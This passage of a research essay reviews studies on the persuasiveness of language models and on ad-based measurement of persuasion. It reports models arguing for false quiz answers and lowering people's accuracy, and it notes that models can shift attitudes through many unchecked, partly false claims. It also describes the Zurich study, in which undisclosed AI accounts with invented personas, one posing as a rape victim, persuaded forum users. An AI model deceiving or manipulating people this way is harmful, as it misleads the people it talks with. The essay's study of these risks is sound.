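Later experiments replaced the single text with a live conversation and gave people more reason to care about the result. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers and also paid human persuaders whenever a quiz taker chose the answer the persuader had to argue for, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. (Other papers often cite this study as Schoenegger et al., after the first author of an earlier version.) The 888 quiz takers each answered ten two-option questions, including general knowledge and forecasts of events two weeks ahead. 180 of them worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

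| | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that followed Claude | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Answers that followed a human | 85.1% | 35.4% |
| Correct answers with Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Correct answers with a human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Correct answers alone | 70.2% | 70.2% |

The first two rows show compliance, the share of answers that followed the persuader. Compliance is a poor measure of persuasion by itself, because a quiz taker who already knows the right answer will comply with anyone who argues for it. When Claude argued for a falsehood, 45.7% of answers followed it, while people working alone chose the wrong answer only about 30% of the time. Compared with the solo group, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for a falsehood. Human persuaders changed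 accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction.

The solo group was an imperfect control because its members could move on after 20 seconds, while everyone else had to spend at least two minutes on each question. Extra time to think probably improves accuracy, in which case the experiment overstates the benefit of honest persuasion and understates the harm of deception. The comparison between Claude and the human persuaders avoids this problem.

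Claude's lead in compliance began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question. Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer, which suggests that quiz takers learned to distrust it. A quiz with only one question would not have shown this decline. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, overall compliance was not significantly higher than with the human persuaders, but DeepSeek deceived people more often. This comparison is weaker because the human persuaders came from the first experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign quiz takers to DeepSeek or a human.

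### Frontier models on political issues

Campaigns want to change opinions rather than answers to factual quizzes. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people. It covered two American issues, whether to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 and whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Participants in the treatment groups chatted with a model that argued for one side, while most of the control group watched an unrelated video. Everyone gave their opinion immediately afterwards.

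On college fees, another group watched a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. It raised the share of people supporting the policy by 13.5 points, compared with an average of 20.3 for the models. On the minimum wage, a technical fault left viewers with a blank page instead of the advertisement, so the researchers took an estimate from an earlier experiment and reweighted it to match the new participants. The estimated effect of the advertisement was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the models. The college fees comparison is more reliable because it didn't depend on an estimate from another experiment.

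This comparison can help a campaign choose between a chatbot and a video, but it doesn't establish that AI argues better than people. The chatbots typically wrote over 600 words and, unlike a short video, could answer objections. A human volunteer in the same chat window might have been more persuasive than both.

In the second experiment, each model argued against the participant's stated view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. These figures average over two prompts, and the prompt changed who won:

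| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to persuade with information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |

An earlier study of 76,977 people found that information was the best strategy, but in this study it nearly halved GPT-5's effect. The standard errors in this table are between 3 and 5.5 points, partly because the effects varied between issues and between directions of argument. The study covered only two issues, so it provides little evidence about how the models would rank on others.

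### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited much stronger human persuaders. Their four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. Their chat partner, assigned at random, was an AI system, a human persuader or, as a control, a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. Nobody told them whether their partner was human.

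The first human persuaders were ordinary workers from Prolific. The second group qualified by finishing in roughly the top tenth of a 1,154-person tournament on the same task. The researchers also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the third experiment, the human persuaders were professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

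| Human persuaders | Number | Effect compared with neutral chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament qualifiers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, moved participants by about 13 points. In two four-hour coaching sessions, debaters chatted with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and reviewed how far each of their own conversations had changed someone's view. They improved by only 1.0 point, with a 95% interval of −0.5 to 2.5. The last row of the table comes from a separate analysis in which the AI led the uncoached debaters by 6.0 points, so the table understates how much coaching narrowed the gap.

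The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount it wrote. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6 points). The chat rules also held people back, because nobody could paste in prepared text and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaign team with a file of ready answers might narrow the gap.

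Limiting the AI also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. The groups of persuaders that made more claims changed attitudes more, and the total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate ones. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had lied. A model could therefore score well on attitude change while misinforming people, which the score would not show.

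In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to raise money for Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had a neutral conversation, those who talked to Claude gave 21.3p more and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio is imprecise, because the 95% interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5p to 11.6p. The 14.7p difference is better established, with an interval of 11.3p to 18.1p. The canvassers had to work in writing and might have done better in person.

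Dropouts can bias such comparisons even after random assignment. If annoyed participants leave before the final question, their persuader will look more effective. Between 3.5% and 5% of participants left after meeting their partner, and in the first two experiments more left the human persuaders than left the AI. The researchers recalculated the results after removing the most or least favourable scores from the groups with fewer dropouts, and the AI stayed ahead even in the worst case.

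### Guessing what the researcher wants

Some participants work out which answer the researcher hopes for and give it, which psychologists call a demand effect. An ordinary control group doesn't remove this effect, because participants who have just heard 14 minutes of argument for a policy can guess the hoped-for answer, while those who chatted about a neutral topic cannot. The 13-point difference between the AI and the control group may therefore be partly a demand effect.

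Politeness distorts the AI's lead over the debaters less, because both argued for the same policies and much of the effect should cancel out. It cancels completely only if people are equally polite to humans and machines. Hiding the partner's identity helps, but people often guess it. In the quiz, Liu and colleagues found that 91% of people paired with Claude identified it as an AI.

Paying quiz takers for correct answers discourages them from accepting a false argument just to be agreeable, because they lose money if they do. This only works for questions with a correct answer, since nobody can fairly pay people for holding the right opinion on the minimum wage. Asking for real donations makes polite agreement cost money on matters of opinion too, but only a little. Some people may happily give 50p to look generous, especially out of a bonus they didn't expect.

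### Effects months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited their participants back for a follow-up survey, which they had not preregistered. A little over two thirds of the participants in the first three experiments (2,782 people) rated the policies again, between five and ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

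The researchers argue that inattention or a wish to please can hardly explain an effect that lasts for months. This argument is convincing for the 1.9 points that remained. The other 11 could have been politeness, or real changes of opinion that faded as people forgot the arguments or heard opposing ones. A single late follow-up cannot separate these explanations or show when the decline happened. A conversation just before an election could help a campaign a lot if most of the effect lasts for a week, but may achieve little if it disappears overnight.

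Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave this time. This is discouraging for a charity that wants monthly donors, but it matters less for one collecting single gifts, because it keeps the money from the first conversation.

### Paid attention and paid samples

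Participants in these experiments gave the messages far more attention than most messages get. They earned about £12 an hour, or about £2.80 for a 14-minute conversation. Outside a study, many people would never start one. If 2 in 100 people accepted an invitation to chat and their opinions moved by 12.9 points, the average effect on everyone invited would be 0.26 points. The campaign advertisement has the same problem, because viewers at home could ignore it.

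Rewards for correct answers probably make this problem worse by giving participants another reason to concentrate. Follow-up surveys and real donations don't solve it, since they still measure effects on people who were paid to read the text. Researchers can solve it with a field experiment in which they randomly choose whom to invite, then compare everyone they invited, including those who ignored the invitation, with everyone they didn't.

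The experiments above also mostly recruited through Prolific, whose members choose to take surveys for money. Hackenburg and colleagues found a significant lead for the AI in 45 of 49 subgroups, defined by traits such as demographics and politics, so weighting the sample to match the population would probably change the result little. But weighting can't represent people who would refuse to discuss politics with a stranger online.

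### Attitudes and actions

A person can agree with a cause without acting on it. Several of the same researchers measured both agreement and action in Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. In two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK, an AI model tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons and farm animals. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website and agreeing to receive emails from the organisation. Compared with a neutral conversation, the persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

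The versions of the conversation that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. The researchers call the effects uncorrelated, but with so few conditions, a moderate relationship is still possible. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first correlation and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second.

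Two other findings make the separation between attitudes and behaviour more believable. Facts about the issue were among the best ways to change attitudes, but they raised signing by only 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies. A prompt that let the model combine strategies raised it by 23.7 points. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who had. An experiment that measured only attitudes would record no effect on someone who already agreed completely, even if that person went on to sign.

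In the contest with the canvassers, the researchers told Claude to raise money by explaining what individual donations achieve, an approach that had worked in the petition experiments. Claude beat people on both attitudes and donations, but the prompt that had changed opinions on policy was not the one used to raise money. A charity that picks its appeal by attitude change alone could still choose the wrong one for raising money.

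Donations and petitions measure what people do rather than what they say they would do, but only for small, immediate actions. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than starting a monthly payment from one's own bank account, which neither study measured.

### Averaging different outcomes

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons between language models and humans from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It put the different scales into a common unit by dividing each difference by the standard deviation of its outcome, with a small correction for sample size. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the models, with a 95% interval of −0.05 to 0.09. That is practically zero, but sampling error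 could not explain about 76% of the variation between the results.

The 12 comparisons are expressed in a common unit, but they measured different outcomes. Eight used attitudes or support for a policy, one used compliance in an early version of the quiz, one used people's intentions, and two used perceived message effectiveness. This last measure is essentially a convincingness rating, but Hölbling and colleagues classed it as an attitude outcome. They recognised that such ratings may overstate persuasion and, where a study had several outcomes, used the one closest to a change in belief or behaviour.

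An average near zero could hide opposite results on different measures. Suppose models led humans by 0.3 standard deviations on convincingness ratings but trailed by 0.1 on attitude change. If the ratings carried 30% of the weight, the average would be $0.3 \times 0.3 - 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.02$. A reader would conclude that models and humans were equally persuasive, even though the models' texts were rated more convincing and changed attitudes less. It is unknown whether anything like this happened, because the researchers recorded the type of outcome but tested only whether results varied with the model, the conversation format and the subject.

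In the quiz, Claude's overall lead in compliance was 7.6 points, or almost 0.4 standard deviations, far from the average of 0.02. The lead was also about three times as large when Claude argued for wrong answers as when it argued for right ones. A single number leaves out such differences, which matter because a health agency would care about persuasion toward right answers and a fraud investigator about persuasion toward wrong ones.

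The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the average covers models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and includes none of the 2026 experiments. An updated analysis should average each outcome separately. The original researchers could not do this because they had only one comparison on compliance, one on intentions and none on donations.

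## Clicks and conversions as measures of persuasion

Advertising data avoid two weaknesses of paid experiments, because people aren't paid to read advertisements and few wonder what a researcher hopes they will do. In *Evaluation Metrics for Persuasive NLP with Google AdWords* (2010), Guerini, Strapparava and Stock proposed testing persuasive text with Google's advertising system, now called Google Ads. A researcher enters two versions of an advertisement, sets the system to alternate between them, and compares how many people click, how long they stay on the website and how many convert. The researcher pays for clicks rather than impressions, so a test with about 3,000 impressions cost little more than a euro.

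In pilot tests, the researchers promoted a humorous Italian book about temporary work to people who searched for the Italian word for temporary workers. The headline "Are you temporarily employed?" received 24 clicks from 1,434 impressions, while the book's ironic title, "Are you differently employed?", received 7 from 1,371. Irony may not explain this gap, because Google highlights words that match the search, and only the plain headline contained one. When the researchers changed the plain headline to "Are you unemployed?", it received 23 clicks from 2,013 impressions and the ironic one received 14 from 1,903, a difference that could easily be chance. They attributed the first gap to the highlighting, but the new headline was also less relevant to the search.

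Visitors who clicked on the ironic headline in this later test stayed on the website for about three minutes, compared with one minute for the others. Guerini and colleagues concluded that irony had made these visitors more interested. But the ironic headline got only 14 clicks, so one or two long visits could explain the difference.

Their follow-up, *Ecological Evaluation of Persuasive Messages Using Google AdWords* (2012), compared ads for medieval frescoes in Trento that used mild adjectives ("gentle knight") with ads that used strong ones ("valorous knight"). One test produced 51 clicks from 38,082 impressions and the other 18 from 986, and neither showed a significant difference overall. When the researchers broke the results down by search phrase and page position, they reported two significant results in favour of the mild wording. The published rates for the phrase "medieval art"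 correspond to five clicks against one, and an exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.11, not below 0.01 as they reported. The result for page position is based on three clicks against one.

Guerini and colleagues also advised researchers to stop a test as soon as Google's software found a significant difference. If a researcher checks ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 19%. The pilots show that such tests are cheap and quick, but the pilots themselves were far too small to measure the effect of an adjective.

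### From auction to donation

Suppose the wells charity advertises on Facebook, which runs an auction for the advertising space each time someone opens the app. According to *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022), an advertisement's score in the auction combines the advertiser's bid, the estimated probability that this person will take the action the advertiser wants, and a measure of quality that reflects, for example, how often people hide the advertisement. The winner pays the smallest amount that would have won. The wording can change the estimated probability, so two texts with equal bids may win different auctions and reach different people, even within one test.

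If the charity wins, the app displays its advertisement and Facebook counts an impression, whether or not the person reads it. A tap counts as a click and opens the landing page, the page on the charity's website that the advertisement links to. If the person donates, a thank-you page loads. It contains a conversion pixel, a small piece of code that reports the donation to Facebook. Facebook can then match the donation to the earlier impression. If the charity puts the code on the donation form instead, it will also count people who left without donating.

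An advertisement can gain clicks because it wins more auctions and is displayed more often, even if its text is no more persuasive. In *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (2025), Liu, Haque and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, compared template advertisements on a search engine with ones that Claude Haiku wrote for 10,000 search keywords. The model's advertisements received 8% more clicks on mobile phones and 9% more on desktop computers. The paper's abstract describes this as a click-through rate up to 9% higher. But impressions also rose, by 8% on mobile and 12% on desktop, and neither change in the click-through rate was statistically significant. The extra clicks came mainly from the search engine displaying the advertisements more often, which is useful to a retailer but is little evidence that the model's text was more persuasive. The researchers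 didn't report conversions.

### When clicks and conversions disagree

In the following invented example, the charity runs two texts, A and B. Each gets 10,000 impressions and costs 20p per click. People see one of the two texts at random, and three people in each group would have donated without any advertisement.

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 400 | 200 |
| Click-through rate | 4% | 2% |
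| Conversion rate | 1% | 3% |
| Conversions | 4 | 6 |
| Incremental conversions | 1 | 3 |
| Cost | £80 | £40 |
| Cost per incremental conversion | £80 | £13 |

Text A might get twice as many clicks as text B, while text B brings in more donations for half the money. Guerini and colleagues recognised that a message might have a lower click-through rate but a higher conversion rate than another, and recommended combining several measures.

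Text B brings in two more donations per 10,000 impressions than text A, whether or not the charity subtracts the three that would have happened anyway. The charity needs the subtraction only to decide whether to advertise at all, because text A caused just one of its four recorded donations.

The conversion rates are harder to interpret than the conversions. Random assignment makes the two groups of viewers comparable, but the people who click in each group may still differ. People who clicked on text B might donate more often because the text convinced them, or because it attracted only people who were already willing to give. The 2010 comparison of time spent on the website has the same problem. Conversions per impression include everyone who was shown the advertisement, even those who ignored it.

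Some clicks have causes other than persuasion. A headline such as "You won't believe what they found in this well" attracts curious people with no interest in donating. Accidental taps and automated programs (bots) also add clicks, although platforms try to filter these out. Suppose texts A and B have click-through rates of 4% and 2%, and one impression in 100 leads to an accidental tap, whichever text appears. The deliberate click-through rates are then 3% and 1%, so A's rate is three times B's rather than twice, but the difference is still two percentage points. Clicks from curiosity don't cancel out of the difference in this way, because one text may arouse more curiosity than the other.

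A text can also lose clicks by being informative. If the charity adds "£10 a month" to its headline, people who would never pay that much have no reason to click. In another of the 2010 pilots, on an Italian job site, a plain advertisement for humorous books received 10 clicks from 2,026 impressions, while one with an ironic picture received 2 from 2,144. Guerini and colleagues suggested that job seekers could tell from the picture that the advertisement wasn't for them. An advertiser who pays per click benefits when such people don't click.

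Conversions also depend on more than the text. Few people will complete a slow or confusing donation form, whatever the advertisement said. Sending readers of both texts to the same page doesn't fully solve this, because a page full of audited accounts suits the figures version of the appeal better than the story about the girl. The charity can instead test each text with each of two landing pages. Guerini and colleagues proposed studying the landing page alone by using the same advertisement and randomly varying the page that opens after a click.

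Clicks also depend on what people already intended to do. Someone who searches for a charity by name probably already plans to visit its website, so a click on its advertisement is weak evidence that the text was persuasive.

### Why advertisers count clicks

Clicks are much more common than conversions, so a test that counts clicks needs far fewer impressions. To compare proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of impressions for each version is approximately

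$$
n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}
$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a difference of this size, at 80%. Distinguishing a click-through rate of 3.3% from one of 3.1% takes about 121,000 impressions per version. If 2% of clicks convert for both versions, they get 6.6 and 6.2 conversions per 10,000 impressions, and detecting that difference takes about 6.3 million impressions per version. At 20p a click, the whole test would cost around £1,600 if it compared clicks and £80,000 if it compared conversions.

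Measuring conversions instead of clicks takes about 50 times as many impressions, because only one click in 50 converts. When events are rare and the relative difference between the texts stays the same, the required sample is roughly inversely proportional to the event's frequency.

The formula also assumes that impressions are independent, which they aren't if the same people see the advertisement repeatedly. In that case, the charity should assign each person to one text and calculate the sample size in people, because showing the advertisement ten times to one person provides less information than showing it once to each of ten people.

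Profit is harder still to measure. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), Lewis and Rao analysed 25 large experiments in which American retailers and financial firms had spent $2.8 million on advertisements. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. With an interval that wide, a firm might be unable to tell a 50% loss from a 50% profit.

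An earlier version, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), shows why with a typical retail campaign. The campaign costs 14 cents per person, and the retailer keeps half of each sale as gross profit, so a 25% return requires an extra 35 cents of sales per person. Sales average $7 per person over the campaign, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot. An experiment with two million people would probably detect the extra 35 cents, but one with 200,000 would miss it about three times in four. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even.

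The firms were large and well known, and Lewis and Rao caution that their results may not apply to small firms or new products. A charity that receives few donations without advertising has less background noise. But these experiments compared an advertisement with no advertisement, and the difference in effect between two wordings is probably smaller.

Clicks are therefore a practical choice for comparing many texts, and Meta has used them to train a model that writes ads. A sensible compromise is to use clicks to eliminate the clear failures and spend the remaining budget measuring conversions for the two or three texts that did best on clicks. This fails if the best text for conversions gets so few clicks that it is eliminated, as text B would be.

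### Attribution and retargeting

To report how many conversions an advertisement produced, a platform needs a rule for assigning credit, which marketers call attribution. Last-click attribution credits the last advertisement the person clicked before the conversion, usually within a set number of days.

This rule can credit an advertisement for a purchase it didn't cause. The American Marketing Association gives the example of someone who takes two weeks to choose a mattress and meanwhile sees dozens of retargeting advertisements, which target people who have visited a seller's website. They will probably click on one before buying the mattress they had planned to buy anyway, and the platform credits that click with the sale.

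Last-click attribution can also miss effects. A person who reads the charity's advertisement, doesn't click and sends a cheque a week later counts as someone the text failed to persuade. The retailers that Lewis and Rao studied made most of their sales in physical shops, where a purchase doesn't follow directly from a click.

When texts are compared by attributed conversions, a text can score well because it attracts people who were about to convert anyway. For example, "Finish your donation" may get many last clicks from people with a half-completed form, while a text that introduces the charity to new people gets little credit for donations they make weeks later.

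### Holdout tests and ghost ads

A holdout test compares conversions in a randomly chosen control group that never sees the advertisement with conversions in the rest of the audience. Conversions must be recorded in the same way for both groups, but the test does not require clicks or the attribution of each donation to a particular advertisement.

Many people in the group eligible to see the advertisement never do, because they don't go online or because another advertiser wins the auction. Comparing only those who saw it with the whole control group would be biased, since people who see more advertisements also tend to do more online. The simplest valid method compares everyone in the two groups, whether or not they saw the advertisement. Suppose 0.50% of the eligible group donate and 0.46% of the control group do, a difference of 0.04 percentage points. If 80% of the eligible group saw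 the advertisement, its effect on them was 0.04 / 0.8 = 0.05 percentage points. This estimate is unbiased, but including people who never saw the advertisement makes it noisier.

Some researchers show the control group an unrelated advertisement, often for a charity, and compare the people who saw it with those who saw the advertisement being tested. This stopped working when platforms began to choose viewers by their predicted responses. In *Ghost Ads* (2016), Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer describe a maker of expensive women's shoes whose control group sees an appeal to rescue sea turtles. The platform learns to show the shoe advertisement to people who like fashion and the turtle appeal to people who like nature. The people who like fashion would have bought more shoes anyway, so the comparison overstates the advertisement's effect.

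With ghost ads, the platform records each time it would have shown the shoe advertisement to someone in the control group, then shows whichever advertisement would have appeared if the shoe company had not been advertising. The researcher can then compare people who saw the shoe advertisement with people in the control group who would have seen it. Johnson and colleagues found this hard on Google's display network, because websites there can reject an advertisement after Google has chosen it. They therefore ran a simulated auction for people in both groups and compared those it predicted would see the advertisement.

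The retargeting test covered 566,377 people who had recently looked at products on a sports and outdoors retailer's website. Over two weeks, the advertisements increased site visits by 17.2% and sales by 10.8%. Without the predictions, the experiment would have needed to be roughly 6 to 16 times larger to produce equally precise estimates.

The sales increase came to about $110,000, and the campaign cost $30,500, so the retailer would need to keep about 28% of each sale as profit to break even. The 95% interval for the increase runs from about $47,000 to $172,000, which means the break-even margin could be anywhere from 18% to 64%. The advertisements almost certainly increased sales, but the experiment doesn't show whether they made money.

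The method also determines what the advertisement is compared with. If the control group sees an appeal about turtles, the shoe company's advertisement is compared with a harmless alternative. With ghost ads, the control group sees whatever would run if the company stopped advertising, which may be a competitor's advertisement. Part of the measured effect may then come from keeping a competitor off the screen, which has little to do with how persuasive the text is.

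A holdout test measures the effect of the whole advertisement, including its picture and its value as a reminder. People who had left a pair of boots in an online basket may only have needed to see the boots again. To measure the effect of the text separately, an advertiser needs three randomly assigned groups. Two see advertisements with the same picture but different texts, and the third sees neither. Ghost records, which log when people in the third group would have been shown each advertisement, let that group serve as the control for both texts.

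In *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (2017), Johnson and colleagues applied such experiments to 432 campaigns on Google's network, with an average of four million people each. The median increase was 17% for visits to the advertiser's website and 8% for conversions. The retargeting test showed the same pattern, so the percentage increase in visits isn't a reliable forecast of the percentage increase in sales.

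### Estimates without a control group

Many advertisers compare people who saw an advertisement with people who didn't, adjusting for differences between the two groups, instead of running experiments. Lewis and Rao quote the president of comScore, which sells audience data, who in 2008 called such comparisons "straightforward" and reported a 300% improvement among people who had seen the advertising.

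Lewis and Rao explain how a small difference between the groups can overwhelm an advertisement's effect. If showing the advertisement to someone costs half a cent and each extra sale earns $30, the advertisement breaks even by persuading one person in 6,000 to buy. They calculate that if the people who see it have a 10% higher probability of buying anyway, the bias is 600 times the true effect. This holds only if "10%" means ten percentage points, which is a large difference. If 1% of people would buy anyway and the targeted group is 10% more likely to do so, the gap is 0.1 percentage points, or six times the true effect, which is still far too much bias for a useful estimate.

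Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer tested whether better data and statistics could make up for the lack of a control group. They used 663 experiments that American advertisers had run on Facebook, each with at least a million people eligible to see the advertisement. The median experiment included 7.4 million people and lasted 30 days. For each one, the researchers set aside the control group and tried to reproduce the experiment's result by comparing people in the eligible group who had seen the advertisement with those who hadn't. They had more than 5,000 facts about each person, including age, interests, recent activity and Facebook's prediction of whether the person would convert.

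Matching compares people with similar estimated probabilities of seeing the advertisement. Double machine learning uses one model to predict who sees the advertisement and another to predict who converts, then looks for a relationship between the two models' errors. The table gives the median increase estimated with each method.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
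| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying or registering | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For final steps, the better method's median was almost five times that of the experiments. Gordon and colleagues attribute this gap more to the data than to the models. Whether someone sees an advertisement depends on details of each auction, such as who else was bidding at that moment, and Facebook doesn't store most of these details. Most advertisers have less detailed data than this study used, so their own estimates are unlikely to be more accurate.

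The result agrees with an earlier study of 15 Facebook experiments, *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, by Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava. In half of the experiments, every method without a control group misjudged the percentage increase in purchases by a factor of three. Both studies had co-authors at Facebook, which sells advertising and offers the experiments for free. Facebook might prefer to publish effects larger than 5%, so the findings don't look self-serving.

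### Privacy and moderation

A platform can count a conversion only if it can connect the donation to the person who saw the advertisement. Websites often do this with cookies, small files that identify a browser. If someone sees the advertisement on a phone and donates on a laptop, or deletes the cookies in between, the platform can't connect the two. In an experiment, a person's new cookie may also fall into the other group, which makes the groups look more alike. Johnson and colleagues therefore treated their estimates of extra visits and sales as lower bounds. Facebook has less trouble with this because people log in with the same account on every device.

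Privacy rules that let people refuse tracking have a similar effect. If half of all donations go unrecorded regardless of which text people saw, six donations against four will be recorded, on average, as three against two. The better text still leads, but the charity needs about twice as many impressions to be sure of it. If people who refuse tracking prefer different texts from people who accept it, the recorded donations may favour the less persuasive text.

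Limits on how long platforms keep personal data also affect research. Gordon and colleagues started with 850 experiments but had to drop some when they added double machine learning, because Facebook no longer held the necessary individual records. Independent researchers usually have no access to such records and must rely on the platform's totals.

Platforms also limit which texts an advertiser can test. The search engine in the Amazon study limited headlines to 30 characters, too few for an argument. In 2012, Google took up to several days to review a new advertisement. Before approval, it showed the advertisement only on its own search pages, to people who had turned off the filter for explicit content. A researcher who used data from this period could have mistaken that unusual audience's reactions for the public's. Platforms also reject some advertisements, so researchers can learn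 little from field data about the persuasiveness of text that breaks platform rules, which may concern a safety team most.

### Consent

Guerini and colleagues saw an advantage in their subjects being "totally unaware of being tested". This removes the wish to please a researcher, but it also means that nobody agreed to take part or could withdraw. The lack of consent matters little for two descriptions of a fresco, because the advertisements were recognisable as advertisements, promoted a real attraction and asked for nothing risky.

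In an experiment that ran for several months up to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to write comments on ChangeMyView, the forum OpenAI had drawn on for its persuasion test. They posted the comments from accounts that appeared to belong to people. Some accounts claimed invented personal histories, including that of a rape victim. Users believed they were discussing their views with another person. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and objected that the researchers had not asked for their permission or the users' consent. After widespread criticism, the researchers decided not to publish their results.

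The design is appealing because the forum's users report when they change their minds, without being paid. But they had come to talk to people, and they were deceived about who was speaking and led to sympathize with an invented victim, neither of which happens with an advertisement for frescoes.

Researchers could ask the moderators first, then invite users to join a study in which some replies come from AI, without saying which. Users who accept may be more open to persuasion than those who refuse, and they will read more suspiciously. The study is somewhat less realistic as a result, but random assignment among volunteers still allows a fair comparison between texts. Telling people only afterwards that they took part protects them less, because they can no longer refuse.

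### Advertisements in chatbots

Advertisers can count impressions, clicks and conversions for advertisements in AI chatbots too, but the counts are harder to interpret because the chatbot's answer can also affect whether people click. Someone who asks a chatbot how to help with clean water may see the wells charity's advertisement below the answer. If the chatbot has just explained why broken wells matter, its answer has contributed to the persuasion. If it has warned that many charities repair wells badly, even a good advertisement may get few clicks.

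Clicks also become a less complete record. Instead of clicking, the person can ask the chatbot whether the charity is trustworthy and later type its address into a browser. Suppose 10,000 people see the advertisement and 20 of them donate, five after a click, while 12 people donate in an equally large holdout group. Last-click attribution credits the advertisement with five donations, but the estimate from the holdout is eight. (With numbers this small, the difference between 20 and 12 could be chance, so a real test would need many more people.)

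A useful holdout would assign people rather than single questions to the two groups, because an advertisement in one conversation can influence a donation made after a later one. It would also need to keep the chatbot's answers the same in both groups. If the chatbot describes the charity more warmly whenever it displays the advertisement, the experiment measures the combined effect of the advertisement and the warmer answer. Charities that compare two texts on such a platform need to know whether the reported conversions include the effect of the advertisement, the chatbot's answer, or both.

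## How advertising platforms' delivery distorts comparisons between texts

In the earlier example of texts A and B, people saw one text at random, so only the texts could explain the difference in donations. In the A/B tests that advertising platforms offer, the platform usually decides at random which text each person is eligible to see, but its software then chooses which of the eligible people see it. If the software chooses different kinds of people for each text, the results reflect the audiences as well as the texts. Researchers call this divergent delivery.

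### How a platform chooses who sees a text

*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) describes the process at Meta, where four of the five authors work at least part-time. The charity first sets a target audience, a budget, a bid and an objective, such as reaching as many people as possible or getting clicks. For an A/B test, Meta combines each user's ID with a random number specific to the test, scrambles the result and uses it to assign the user to one text. This step is random, and no user can be in both groups.

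When someone opens the app, the platform has too many advertisements to evaluate each one carefully, so a fast first stage picks candidates for later stages to rank. *LLM Retrieval for Stable and Predictable Ad Recommendations* (Sunkara, Karuppusamy and colleagues, 2026) tests a first stage at Meta in which a language model reads each advertisement's description, sorts the advertisement into categories and uses these to find similar ones. Even before any auction, then, an advertisement's wording can affect who will see it.

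The remaining candidate advertisements go into the auction described earlier, where the predicted response counts towards each one's score. To predict this response, Meta summarises what it knows about a user, such as pages liked and advertisements clicked, in a list of 72 numbers called an embedding.

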